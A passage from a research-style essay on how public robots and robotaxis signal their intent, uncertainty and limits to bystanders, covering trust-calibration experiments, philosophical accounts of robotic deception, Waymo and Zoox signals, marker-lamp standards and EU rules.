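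The effect varied between people, although the subgroups were very small. The recovered trust faded quickly among the 12 participants aged 18 to 24 but lasted through the pause among those aged 25 to 30. The five people with the most negative attitudes to robots trusted the robot even less after its first apology. Several of the more sceptical participants said that on a noisy building site they would prefer immediate action to an apology.

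Naderi and colleagues recommend combining an apology with a correction or with evidence that people can check, such as a photograph of the bricks the robot has counted. They also suggest that after two failures in a row, a robot should ask a person to confirm its results or switch to a safer way of working. Unlike an apology alone, these measures would give people a reason to trust the next result.

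Other evidence suggests that apologies matter less when the stakes are high. Kellij and Kerstholt cite a study by Kox and colleagues in which an artificial agent gave soldiers wrong advice during a house search, and its apologies had no effect on them. They also cite evidence from Kox's work that people lose less trust in an agent after an error if it expressed uncertainty beforehand. Preserving trust this way is helpful if people would otherwise abandon a useful machine because of one mistake, but harmful if the mistake is a good reason to stop relying on it.

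### When a robot sounds unsure too often

People respond less to an alarm that is often false, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. Even a good failure detector can cause it when failures are rare.

In Okamura and Yamada's data, some people ignored a cue even within a few minutes. By the last checkpoint analyzed, only 7% of the group with the written message still triggered it by relying on the drone, compared with 63% of the group with the cartoon eyes, a higher share than when the cues began. These warnings were correct in that people were better at the task than the drone, so this is not the cry-wolf effect. The eyes seem to have failed because people did not connect them with what they should do.

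People can also rely on a robot too little if they take its doubts too seriously. Suppose a robot sorts 1,000 parcels. It is confident about 700 and sorts 95% of them correctly, and it is unsure about 300 and sorts 80% of those correctly, for a total of 905. If a worker takes over whenever the robot is unsure but sorts only 70% of those parcels correctly, the total falls to 875. The robot accurately signaled that it was less reliable than usual on those parcels, but it was still more reliable than the worker.

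Wang's results for the faultless robot hint at this drawback. People followed 93.4% of its advice when it gave only a verdict and 87.8% when it also stated its confidence. Since the advice was always right, people made more mistakes when the robot stated its confidence, whereas stated confidence helped people who worked with the faulty robot. The difference for the faultless robot was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

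The wording and timing of an admission may matter too. Kellij and Kerstholt cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people had less confidence in a language-model system when it began its answers with "I'm not sure, but", whereas "It's not clear, but" did not have this effect. The first phrase suggests that the system may be at fault, while the second suggests that the question is hard. Malle and colleagues write that a robot that talks about its abilities in the middle of an activity can make people suspect that something has gone wrong.

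One remedy, which Yanco advises, is to signal only when the robot is failing. Another, based on Okamura and Yamada's comparison, is to warn people only when they could do better than the robot. *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback* describes a system that varies how much it reveals according to estimates of the person's trust and workload. These approaches are easier to use with an operator whose skills and past choices are on record than with a stranger, although a robot can often assume that a stranger would lose little by stepping aside.

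### When candour earns too much trust

People may also trust a robot more because it admits its limits. In Wang's experiment, people rated the faulty robot's ability at 4.31 when it gave only a verdict and 6.15 when it stated its confidence. The second rating nearly matched the 6.18 they gave the faultless robot with the same kind of statement, even though the faulty robot sometimes missed gunmen.

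Wang and colleagues suggest that this trust may have been partly deserved, because a faulty robot that reports its uncertainty is more useful than one that doesn't. People's behaviour supports this, since they followed less of the robot's wrong advice. But the extra trust could become dangerous if people carried it into situations where the robot's confidence was wrong. People who received the confidence figure also said they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage doesn't explain that, and they had no way of knowing that the camera was the problem.

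Admitting limits before use may be riskier. Wang and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Dzindolet and colleagues told people beforehand why an automated aid might make mistakes. The explanation raised trust but did not help people judge which pieces of advice to accept. Wang and colleagues describe such an explanation as more or less an "excuse" for the machine's errors.

Some designers use a robot's admissions of its limits to make people trust it. In *Tell Me More*, Martelaro, Nneji and colleagues varied how expressive and vulnerable a robot seemed to 61 high-school students, aiming to encourage trust, disclosure and companionship. But a robot can sound vulnerable whether it fails once in ten attempts or once in a thousand, so people can't judge from a vulnerable manner how far to rely on it.

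A warm manner can also raise trust in a robot's competence. In *What's on your mind?* (Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2026), 40 people had three conversations with a robot about personal topics and the symbols on a set of cards. One version of the robot was warm and remembered earlier topics, while the other was neutral. People trusted the warm version more, both emotionally and as a competent source of information, and they were more certain of their judgments. Remembering a conversation is a real ability, so some of the extra trust may have been reasonable.

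Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, found a similar effect with a robot that had no hidden operator. People solved puzzles with either a neutral robot or one that offered encouragement and help when they seemed to be struggling. They trusted the encouraging robot more but were not reliably more accurate with it. This was a small pilot study, and people were not assigned to the two versions entirely at random. Neither experiment tested admissions of limits, but a robot that says "I'm not sure, can you help me?" will often seem friendly as well as candid, and people may respond mainly to the friendliness.

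Regular warnings can also make people overtrust a robot when it is silent. Suppose a robot fails 20 times in 1,000 encounters. If it never gives warnings, people stay alert, and 5% of the failures injure someone, for a total of one injury. Now suppose the robot warns people of 18 of the failures, and nobody is hurt in those. Because people expect a warning, they stand closer when there is none, and the other two failures each have a 60% chance of injuring someone. The expected number of injuries rises to 1.2. A signal that catches 90% of failures can therefore lead to more injuries than no signal at all if people treat silence as a guarantee of safety.

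### Operators, teammates and strangers

None of the main experiments in this section tested bystanders. Desai's participants were operators, and Wang's were team members who had read about their task. Okamura and Yamada trained people before the drone's reliability dropped, and van den Brule's participants had a chance to learn what the gestures meant. Naderi's students read a document about the robot's abilities and limits before they met it. The closest evidence about strangers comes from studies of pedestrians and vehicle displays, but many of those participants had also read what the lights meant or seen them repeatedly.

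Bystanders also have fewer ways of responding, which could affect how much they trust a robot that displays uncertainty. *Display of the Robot's Uncertainty as a Factor of Trust in HRI* (Karikó-Tóth, Mikó and Domonkos, 2024) describes a planned experiment in which an industrial robot arm sorts shapes and sometimes stops for five seconds above a category, as if it can't decide. One group of about 25 people will believe that they are helping it choose, and another will only be able to watch. The researchers expect displayed uncertainty to build trust among those who can help and reduce it among those who can't, but the abstract reports no results. If they are right, displayed uncertainty will usually reduce bystanders' trust, because bystanders can usually only watch. That might be good for bystanders, though, if it makes them keep their distance.

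The stakes in these experiments were also low, since people lost only time, points or a simulated life. Morales, Carter and colleagues note in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* that researchers know little about how people react when a robot damages property or hurts someone. A person who has just seen a robot knock over a shelf may respond to its next warning or apology quite differently from a student who is missing a foam brick in an experiment.

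The experiments also provide little evidence about how long the benefits last. Wang's three missions were part of a study designed to last 90 minutes, and Okamura and Yamada's participants had eight and a half minutes to complete their inspections. Naderi's sessions lasted up to two hours, and the youngest participants' trust was already falling again after a short pause. These studies did not test people again on a later day, so they can't show whether an operator would still heed a confidence signal after a month of false warnings, or whether someone who passes the same delivery robot every morning would still notice its light.

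## What would it mean for a robot to present itself honestly?

The visitor in the hospital corridor did not choose to deal with the humanoid, and its two lenses have given her a false belief about what it can see. A better signal would help her, and she may be entitled to one, depending on what counts as deception and what the people who build and run robots owe to strangers. The robot itself owes her nothing. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) states that robots are tools and that humans are responsible for what robots do.

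### False eyes and hidden cameras

According to the philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), robotic deception has three ingredients. The robot gives a signal, such as a sentence or a humanlike feature. The signal violates the expectations that people normally attach to it. And this serves some further purpose, either the robot's own or that of someone behind it. Danaher then sorts deception by what the signal misrepresents:

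- *External state deception* is about the world outside the robot. A medical robot might give a patient a false impression of her health to tempt her into unnecessary treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks, as when a robot with painted eyes appears to look at someone.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability that the robot has, as when a robot turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

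A robot with painted eyes on its head and cameras in its hips could mislead people in both of the last two ways. Someone who wanted to avoid being filmed would hide from the eyes instead of the cameras.

Danaher thinks hidden state deception is the most worrying kind and superficial state deception is usually not deception. We can't look inside another person's mind, so consistent behaviour is our best evidence of what they feel, and he applies the same standard to robots. He accepts that painted eyes can give a wrong impression, but says people can correct it by looking at more of the robot's behaviour, such as whether its gaze follows people around the room.

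The owner of a companion robot can make such checks for weeks, but a bystander may have two seconds. The argument also works better for a robot's feelings than for its vision, because no inspection can show whether a robot is truly fond of its owner, while an engineer can look up which parts of the floor its cameras cover. A bystander has to judge what the robot can see from its appearance only because nobody has told her what the maker knows.

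Danaher's reason for treating hidden state deception so severely doesn't apply to a bystander either. He regards such deception as betrayal when it undermines a "thick" relationship, such as the friendship a companion robot invites. Driverless cars and robot baristas may have only "thin" relationships with people, where the duties come largely from contracts and user agreements. A bystander has neither a friendship with the robot nor a contract with its maker, so her claim has to rest on the risk that others impose on her.

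For a bystander's physical safety, Danaher's ranking should be reversed. A hidden camera invades her privacy, but false eyes could lead her to walk a child into the robot's path because she thinks it can see them. Public opinion may be closer to Danaher's view. In a survey experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, people disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed, and were more accepting of a robot that lied to spare a patient's feelings. But neither case involved a risk of collision.

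### Honest anthropomorphism and the promise of appearance

Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017), in *Averting Robot Eyes*, proposed "honest anthropomorphism" as one of five privacy principles for home robots. Roughly, it means that a robot's humanlike features should not mislead people about what the robot is doing. Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, classified the ways designers violate this principle. In Danaher's summary, they argue that people respond automatically to humanlike features and so fail to account for abilities that humans lack, such as infrared vision. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly where they work differently from humans.

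The principle matters outside the home too. Schafer and Edwards (2017), in *I Spy, with my Little Sensor*, point out that people protect their privacy with simple habits such as whispering or moving out of someone's line of sight. These habits work only if people know what the other party can sense. They fail around a robot that has forward-facing eyes but senses infrared in every direction. Schafer and Edwards advise makers to avoid such eyes where possible, or to show the robot's real senses in a way people can easily respond to.

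*Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* extends the idea from humanlike features to the whole body. Brooks, a roboticist, says a robot's appearance makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is, and that the robot should keep or slightly exceed that promise. The Roomba, a vacuum cleaner from his former company iRobot, can't climb stairs, and its flat disc shape doesn't suggest that it can. The company's military robot Packbot has tracks like a small tank's, and it drove up rubble-covered staircases in the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant.

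Brooks's advice is commercial, since a customer who feels let down won't buy again. But bystanders aren't the customers, and the hospital might be delighted with a friendly humanoid that gives every visitor the wrong idea of what it can do. The market therefore won't reliably protect visitors from being misled.

Slightly understating what a robot can do is also safe only for some abilities. Nobody gets hurt because a robot is better at stopping for children than it looks. But people may stand too close to a robot that looks weaker than it is, and if a robot looks blind while recording everything, they won't realize they are being recorded. An honest design would therefore slightly understate the abilities that protect people and accurately show those that could harm them.

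In 2010, Boden and colleagues drafted a set of principles for two British research councils. The fourth is that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that their machine nature should be transparent. This does little for the hospital visitor, who is not a user and who knows that the humanoid is a machine but is mistaken about its eyesight.

In their commentary on the principle, Boden and colleagues go further. They want people who deal with a robot, as well as its owners, to be able to find out what kind of machine it is, perhaps through a visible bar code or a public register. That could help someone investigate an accident, but the visitor can't look up a register while holding a toddler's hand. Schafer and Edwards propose widening the principle to cover other misleading designs that affect the rights of users or the general public, particularly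 those that misrepresent a robot's sensors.

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) leaves a similar gap. It grades robots from 0 to 3 by whether they present themselves as humanlike, as having aims of their own and as having a self. For most applications it recommends level 1, in which a humanlike robot makes clear that it is only a machine. A delivery robot that doesn't speak or otherwise imitate a human is at level 0, meaning no deception of this kind, but it could still have a blind spot that nobody would guess from its shape. The humanoid could reach level 1 by saying "I am just a robot", and the visitor would still think it could see the floor.

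### When cuteness is manipulative

Some makers have a commercial reason to make a robot look harmless. The Conversation's *Super cute home robots are coming* presents research on home robots such as Jibo and Kuri, which lacked limbs, speech or the ability to move around. The researchers argue that these visible weaknesses make owners feel in charge and protective, and so less wary of a device with cameras and access to a lot of personal information. In Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026), Ryan Calo warns that a new generation of home robots that someone else designed and controls will exploit people's tendency to bond with fluffy things.

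Pagliarani and colleagues cite evidence that cuteness directly makes robot faces seem more trustworthy. They note that other researchers have called the use of cuteness in home robots a *dark pattern*, a design that exploits a mental bias to steer people into something they wouldn't otherwise want.

A cute design is honest when the robot is light, soft and slow, because its harmless look is accurate. It becomes manipulative when a maker uses it to gain trust that has nothing to do with how the robot behaves. Big eyes, for example, don't make a robot's recordings any more secure. The danger to bystanders is more physical, because a plush cover on a heavy machine encourages children to hug it, including children whose parents have never heard of the product.

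### Fiction, convenience and good intentions

Defenders of humanlike design reply that people often know they are taking part in a fiction. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions machines create to stage magic. On this view, the audience helps create the illusion and need not be fooled by it. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, accept this for audiences that know something about robots, but say it is less likely to hold for naive audiences, young children or older people with cognitive impairments.

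A bystander hasn't chosen to watch a performance, and she may react to the robot as if it were alive even when she knows it isn't. ISPR's *Googly eyes on robots* reports that googly eyes on Marty, a supermarket robot, can have this effect on people who know it is only an object. Even people who choose to watch a performance can be wrong about facts that matter for their safety. The crowd in Xinjiang knew they were watching a performance, but they couldn't tell from that whether the robot could detect a boy who leaned in.

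Another reply is that humanlike cues make machines easier to deal with. Danaher describes a version of this argument by Damiano and Dumouchel, who hold that whether a robot's emotional cues are true or false depends on how well they help people and robots coordinate, not on what is going on inside the machine. Bystanders in a corridor also found it easier to interpret a virtual head that looked where the robot was going than a light, so a ban on heads and eyes could make robots harder to pass.

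But this defence covers only cues that help people coordinate. The humanoid's lenses fail Damiano and Dumouchel's own test, because they lead the visitor to misjudge where it is safe to walk. A maker could keep the useful part, a head that turns to show direction, and clearly mark the areas the robot can't see.

A third defence is that nobody meant to deceive anyone. Engineers may have put the humanoid's cameras at head height simply because the view is good from there. Sharkey and Sharkey report that Sorell and Draper count something as deception only if someone creates the false belief intentionally. Danaher's definition might also excuse the maker, since the cameras would serve no ulterior purpose.

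Sharkey and Sharkey argue that deception can occur without intention. The viceroy butterfly is edible, but birds avoid it because it unintentionally resembles a species they can't eat. Some people with dementia believe an ordinary baby doll is a real child, although its manufacturer meant it as a toy. Sharkey and Sharkey therefore judge deception in robotics by its likely effects on people.

Intention matters to how much we should blame the maker, but the visitor's risk is the same whether or not the maker meant to mislead. A maker who learns that people misread the lenses and leaves them unchanged can no longer claim to be innocent. Babel and colleagues call designers' failure to acknowledge such effects a "sin of omission", and Aroyo and colleagues say that robot deception can result from negligence.

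This responsibility must have some limit. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) separates the humanlike qualities that developers design into a robot from those that people perceive in it. Carli and Najjar (2023), in *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics*, suggest that trying to eliminate deception entirely may be pointless, because people naturally see human traits in objects. A maker can't prevent every false belief about a robot, but it can test which ones about sensing, strength and stopping are common among strangers, and correct those.

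### The bystander's claim to be told

The case for a duty to signal starts with the danger that a robot in a hospital corridor poses to visitors, for the sake of the hospital's convenience and the maker's profit. The visitors did not agree to this danger, and many gain nothing from it. If the maker knows about a limit that visitors can't discover for themselves, and could easily warn them in time to avoid harm, then by keeping quiet the maker treats their safety as less important than a tidy design.

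A user has a weaker claim of this kind, because she can read the manual, weigh the benefits and decide not to buy the robot. A bystander may have no chance to learn about the risk until she is exposed to it.

A company can't treat a risk as too small to mention just because it is negligible for each bystander. Suppose a robot passes 2,000 people a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of injury. None of them would change their route to avoid that risk. But the robot will injure someone about every 500 days, and a company with 500 such robots should expect about one injury a day.

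Bystanders also need information they can act on, and sometimes a way to make the robot move or stop. Under Brooks's second law, robots must not take away people's agency, particularly when the robots are failing. Brooks describes driverless cars that stopped at fires, sometimes on top of the hoses, while the firefighters could neither move them nor communicate with them. A message such as "I am stuck" would have been honest but of little use to the firefighters.

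People can be warned of a risk without consenting to it, because they may have no real choice about taking it. The visitor may hear that the humanoid can't see the floor and still have to use the corridor to reach a patient.

### Who bears the cost of a warning?

The most serious objection to a duty to signal is that it could shift the work of preventing accidents from the maker to the public. A warning sticker costs far less than a second floor-facing camera, so a maker who can satisfy the duty with the sticker has little reason to fit the camera. After an accident, the sticker also makes the injured person look careless.

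The warning takes up the public's attention. If each of the 2,000 people a day spends two seconds on it, that adds up to about 67 minutes a day, or some 556 hours for every injury the robot would otherwise cause. That may be worthwhile to prevent a broken hip, but not a bruise. The company doesn't lose this time itself, so it has an incentive to issue too many warnings and make too few improvements. Responding to the warning also takes the most effort for those least able to do so, such as blind people and toddlers.

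Sometimes people cannot act on a warning about a robot's limitations. In an essay on humanoids, Brooks advises people not to come within three metres of a full-size walking robot, because a robot twice the size of today's small humanoids needs at least eight times as much energy, which can go into its legs when it falls. This is sensible advice to the public, but a poor basis for putting such a robot in a hospital, because no one could follow it while passing the robot in a corridor two metres wide.

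The public can reasonably share some of the burden. Schafer and Edwards give the example of a self-driving robot whose sensors vandals might cover with paint. Hiding the sensors would protect them but make it harder for people to avoid being recorded. The maker could instead leave the sensors visible and rely on the public not to damage them. Schafer and Edwards think people are more likely to cooperate if the robot collects only the data it needs to navigate safely and then destroys it. Bystanders would have to do little and would get more privacy in return, unlike when a warning replaces a missing camera.

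A common answer to the objection is to make the robot safe first and then add signals. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly treat cues as a complement to mechanical and control safeguards. A strict assessment would assume that nobody notices the robot's signals. The humanoid fails this assessment if it walks at normal speed past small children with its floor camera blocked. Its operator should give it smaller crates, fit a lower sensor or keep it out of public corridors, so that signals deal only with the remaining risk.

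This removes the maker's excuse, as long as the maker isn't the only judge of what counts as safe. Otherwise, it can set a low standard and add warning stickers instead of making the robot safer. Even under this rule, signals take up people's attention, so minor remaining risks may not deserve one.

"First" should also describe which measure a maker may rely on, not the order of events. If the humanoid is already in the corridor when someone discovers the blind spot, the visitor needs to know about it today, even if a new sensor will arrive next month. The operator should warn people and either slow the robot down or withdraw it, and the warning should not count as a reason to cancel the sensor.

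The burden-shifting objection is much weaker against the duty not to mislead. Replacing lenses that wrongly suggest a robot can see the floor, or removing a plush cover from a heavy machine, requires nothing of bystanders, so a maker can't refuse on the grounds that it would burden the public. But people may still think a plainer robot can see them, so they may also need a warning.

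## What do robots in public signal today, and what do the rules require?

Waymo and Zoox run driverless taxis, and both companies tell the police in writing what the taxis cannot do. Pedestrians learn much less about these limits from the cars. Most of the signals on the outside of a car show what it is about to do. A few, called *mode signals*, show whether it is driving itself.

### What robotaxis show on the street

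A Waymo car has a light display on the sensor housing on its roof. Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024), a handbook for police and fire crews, says the display may show a "W" logo, a rider's initials, or icons for boarding and for pedestrians crossing.

TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two messages for people outside the car. Waymo announced them almost ten years after Google filed its patent on the idea. Shifting grey and white rectangles mean the car plans to yield to a pedestrian. A yellow pedestrian symbol means the car has detected someone crossing the road, which may help a driver behind understand why it has stopped. But a second pedestrian whom the car has not detected could see the symbol and think it refers to her.

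The display also warns cyclists that a door might open, using an icon of a person getting in or out. Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) cites San Francisco's transport agency as saying that a car door opening into a cyclist's path is the second most common kind of collision that injures or kills someone. Waymo mentions several studies with riders, who get alerts inside the car, but none with the cyclists who have to interpret the icon.

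Zoox's vehicle is symmetrical and can drive in either direction, so its shape doesn't show which end is the front. Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car* reports that reflectors on the 2026 version change colour to make the front easier to identify. Zoox's *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025), a marketing brochure, claims that the lighting "tells other road users what Zoox will do next". Amazon's examples are turn signals and brake lights, which ordinary cars also have.

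Zoox once presented more ambitious plans at an industry workshop. Its slides, in DVN's *AV Communications* (2023), describe directional loudspeakers and a vehicle that pedestrians can talk to. Zoox also warned that some of the proposed displays might need changes to US rules.

Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) lists recorded messages that the current vehicle can play to people outside. One is "The vehicle is about to move. Please stay back." Another tells people that the vehicle won't move and that they can approach. A remote employee has to choose and play each message, so a pedestrian hears a warning only if someone at Zoox is following the situation. The list also includes a warning that the vehicle is recording, but Zoox labels it for a "bad actor", so people who behave well may never hear about the cameras.

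The table sorts the main signals from both companies.

| Signal | What it shows | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's shifting rectangles | The car will yield | Intent |
| Waymo's yellow pedestrian symbol | Someone is crossing | Something the car has detected |
| Waymo's boarding icons | A door may open | Warning about a rider |
| Zoox's green panel lights | The vehicle is driving itself | Mode |
| Zoox's "about to move" recording | The vehicle will set off | Intent |
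| Zoox's flashing amber lights | Other road users should take care | General caution |
| Zoox's amber or red door button | The door is not working normally | Limitation |

The door button is the only signal of a limitation in these documents, and it concerns the doors rather than the driving. None of the signals shows how uncertain the car is. The flashing amber lights come closest, but they don't show what the problem is or what the car will do next.

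### Limits that the police can read about

Zoox's plan for the police lists the conditions excluded from driverless operations in Foster City, California: heavy rain, snow, thick fog, winds above 25 miles per hour, and roads hidden by large puddles or piles of leaves. Waymo's handbook mentions widespread snow or ice on the road.

A pedestrian doesn't necessarily need a sign about these limits. If a company takes its cars off the road in high wind, that limit never affects her. She might need a sign if a storm starts while a car is already out, or if a car misjudges how deep a puddle is.

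The two handbooks also differ on how to tell whether a car is driving itself. On a Zoox, green lights on the service panel mean it is, and orange, purple or no light means it isn't. Waymo's handbook doesn't describe an outside light for this. Officers can confirm that the car is in manual mode by trying to change gear or to switch it on or off. They can stop it from driving itself by opening a door, which would also be useful for bystanders to know.

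Companies can train the police, and Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person at over 150 agencies. But even trained officers may not be able to tell what a car will do. The Police Executive Research Forum quotes a police official named Jones on Waymo's trouble with human traffic control in San Francisco. Jones's motorcycle officers were holding traffic at a junction for a motorcade when a Waymo stopped, then drove around an officer into the motorcade's lane.

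The officer would naturally have taken the stop as obedience, but the car may only have paused while its software planned a way around an obstacle, as with the delivery robot that stopped at police tape and then drove under it. Jones adds that officers could not talk to anyone through the car from the outside. The account is undated and comes from one side, but Lieutenant William White of the Austin police describes a similar problem. He says most of the department's issues with Waymo involve inconsistent responses to traffic control, opportunistic driving and blocked traffic.

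In the clearest incident from 2026, the humanoid's kick in Xinjiang, the boy had neither training nor a handbook.

### Delivery robots and humanoids

Some US states regulate what a delivery robot must show. Virginia's code requires a visible identifying number, a way to identify the operator, and lights at night. These help a pedestrian notice the robot and complain about it afterwards, but they don't show which side it will pass her on or whether it has detected her dog.

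Most of what strangers know about humanoids probably comes from advertising. *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, by Radka, Layne and Cakmak, describes the marketing for three robots offered for homes in 2025. It showed 1X's Neo serving tea and carrying laundry, Figure's robot making coffee, and Tesla's Optimus cracking eggs and playing games with a family. These are marketing claims, and a video of a robot cracking an egg doesn't show how many earlier attempts failed.

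A buyer will soon learn the robot's limits, but a plumber or a visiting child may know it only from the video, and a robot that plays games with a family looks able to tell when a child is underfoot. Radka and colleagues, however, found that 58% of 36 participants preferred single-purpose machines to humanoids overall after comparing them across eight household tasks. Participants also raised concerns about space, safety and privacy.

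### A turquoise lamp for automated driving

The signal closest to becoming a common standard is a lamp that shows only whether a car is driving itself. SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, gives guidelines for the lamp in *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), also known as J3134. SAE first issued the document in 2019 and revised it in December 2025. It is a recommended practice, so carmakers don't have to follow it.

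The lamps are turquoise. Mercedes-Benz announced that it had received the world's first approvals for them, in California and Nevada, for cars with its Drive Pilot system. Drive Pilot drives the car under certain conditions, but a person stays in the driver's seat to take over when prompted. The lamp is more informative here than on a robotaxi because someone who sees a person in the driver's seat may try to make eye contact, not knowing that the system is driving.

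Nevada allows the lamps on production cars from model year 2026. California allows only tests on freeways, for an initial two years, according to Motor1's *Mercedes' New Automated Driving Indicator Lights Are Genius. Here's Why*. The California Highway Patrol adds that Mercedes must own the test cars, a licensed employee must sit in the driver's seat, and the lamps must meet the 2019 version of J3134. The last condition makes a voluntary guideline binding for these cars. Few pedestrians cross freeways, so the tests can't show much about how people on foot respond to the lamps.

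The United Nations bodies that write vehicle regulations have moved towards common rules for the lamp but have not agreed that cars must have one. GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles, adopted recommendations that let each country require, allow or forbid the lamp. OICA, the international association of carmakers, objected to leaving the choice to countries. If countries choose, a carmaker might have to provide the lamp in one country and switch it off in another.

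The lighting working party, GRE, has a task force, TF AVSR, working on the details of the marker lamps. The task force's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025) records that the chair, France, Japan and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA wanted the lamps to be visible from all sides, for pedestrians as well as the police. Its *Status Report* shows that by the following April the task force still had basic questions for GRE, including whether the lamps could pulse and whether they might conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

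Draft specifications from June 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would make front and rear lamps mandatory. The lamps would come on automatically, and nobody could switch them by hand. *ADS marker lamps* (2026), the September draft for a full regulation from the vehicle-lighting expert group GTB, instead sets installation requirements only for vehicles that have the lamps. It also includes a tentative statement that countries may prohibit their use.

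People can learn less from an optional lamp as automated cars become common. Suppose half of all automated cars have one. If 10 of every 100 cars on a street are driving themselves, 95 are unlit and only 5 of those are automated. A pedestrian who assumes that an unlit car has a human driver will nearly always be right. If 90 of the 100 are driving themselves, 55 are unlit and 45 of those are automated, so she will usually be wrong.

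### Bullying and false confidence

Supporters of marker lamps for automated driving systems (ADS) say the lamps would improve public acceptance, help the police enforce traffic law and help emergency vehicles get through. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a September proposal based on similar arguments.

OICA, the carmakers' association, disagrees. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Position paper on ADS marker lamps*, OICA does not seek a mandate in its April 2026 paper and argues that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit on real roads. It warns that people could target marked vehicles for violence, steal their cargo or fake the signal, and it also mentions risks to children.

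How much a lamp raises the risk of targeting depends on how recognisable the vehicle already is. Anyone who wants to block a Waymo can recognise it by its roof sensors, so a lamp would make little difference. A Mercedes with Drive Pilot looks like any other Mercedes, and an automated lorry might look like any other lorry. On these vehicles, a lamp would show both a pedestrian checking for the driver's attention and a thief that the vehicle is driving itself. BSI, the British standards body, assumes in its guidance on visual communication from purpose-built driverless vehicles that their design will be unique. That assumption fits Zoox's symmetrical vehicle better than Waymo's converted Jaguar.

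OICA's demand for real-world evidence is reasonable, but hard to meet while regulators allow the lamps on so few cars. The carmakers OICA represents also have a commercial interest in keeping the lamps optional.

False confidence seems a more serious problem for pedestrians. The two-lane crossing experiment showed that some people already assume automated cars will stop for them. A turquoise lamp would make those cars easier to identify, so these people might step out in front of them. But the lamp means only that the software is driving, and it would stay lit even if the software had failed to detect someone. Omitting the lamp would not correct the assumption, since people can make it about any car with a row of sensors on the roof. Tests on city streets are needed to find out whether the lamp makes people more or less careful.

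### Who has a right to be told?

Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that the United States has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles, so developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough. For robots more generally, European law and several international standards cover communication with people, though few of them provide much for bystanders.

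| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires robots or makers to show | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Mainly operators, with some protection for anyone in a danger zone | Planned actions (to operators) and warnings about remaining risks | Yes, from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People who interact directly with an AI system | That it is an AI system | Yes |
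| ISO 10218:2025 | People who work near industrial robots | No set way to show intent or confidence | Only if a law or contract says so |
| IEEE 7001 | Several groups, including bystanders | Depends on the level of transparency | Only if a law or contract says so |
| SAE J3134 | Other road users | That the car is driving itself | Only if a law or permit says so |

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring an intent signal. Annex III requires certain machines to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including what they are "going to do and why". The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January in the original text.

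The duty applies only "where relevant", and only to machines that have some self-evolving behaviour and can work with varying levels of autonomy. A maker might argue that this excludes a robot whose software doesn't change after sale. The duty is also owed only to operators, a group that covers people who install, run, adjust, clean, repair or move the machine. A visitor walking towards a humanoid in a corridor would therefore have no claim to know its planned actions, unlike the nurse who sent it there.

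The visitor counts instead as an "exposed person" if she is in a danger zone. The Regulation protects her mainly through its general safety duties. A maker must first remove or reduce hazards by design, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about the remaining risks. The moral argument for making a robot safe before adding signals follows the same order. The maker must also provide any necessary warnings about remaining risks, which could include a sign or sound indicating that the humanoid's camera is blocked. However, the Regulation doesn't explicitly require a robot to signal uncertainty to passers-by.

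The AI Act requires much less. Under Article 50, providers must make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. A humanoid is obviously a machine, but it may not be obvious whether software or a remote human is controlling it. It is also unclear whether walking past a robot counts as interacting with it. Even if it does, Article 50 doesn't require providers to tell people what the robot can sense.

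Another part of Article 50 does cover bystanders. Anyone who uses a system to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must generally inform the people exposed to it. Anyone using a robot to guess the visitor's mood would therefore need to tell her, but the article doesn't require them to tell her that the robot can't detect her child.

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Bector and colleagues point out that its 2025 edition sets limits on speed, distance and contact force where people and robots work together, but does not specify how a robot should communicate its intent or confidence. The standard also excludes service robots in places open to the public, so a hospital could not rely on it for a humanoid in a visitors' corridor.

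Cutting the power makes many industrial robots safe, but a walking robot that has to balance will fall over. People nearby therefore need to know where it might fall, even when it has stopped. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance. Because it is for industrial robots, it may not help the visitor either.

IEEE 7001 is the only one of these standards that treats bystanders as a separate audience for transparency. It sets testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users, accident investigators and the general public. The standard is voluntary, but a hospital could require a given level in its contract with the humanoid's supplier.

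## How could an honest signal be designed and tested?

A hospital could require transparency in its contract for the humanoid, but someone would still have to decide what the robot shows, when it shows it and how to check that visitors understand. The hospital corridor is a useful example for working through these decisions. The figures below for the robot and its visitors are invented, except those from a named study.

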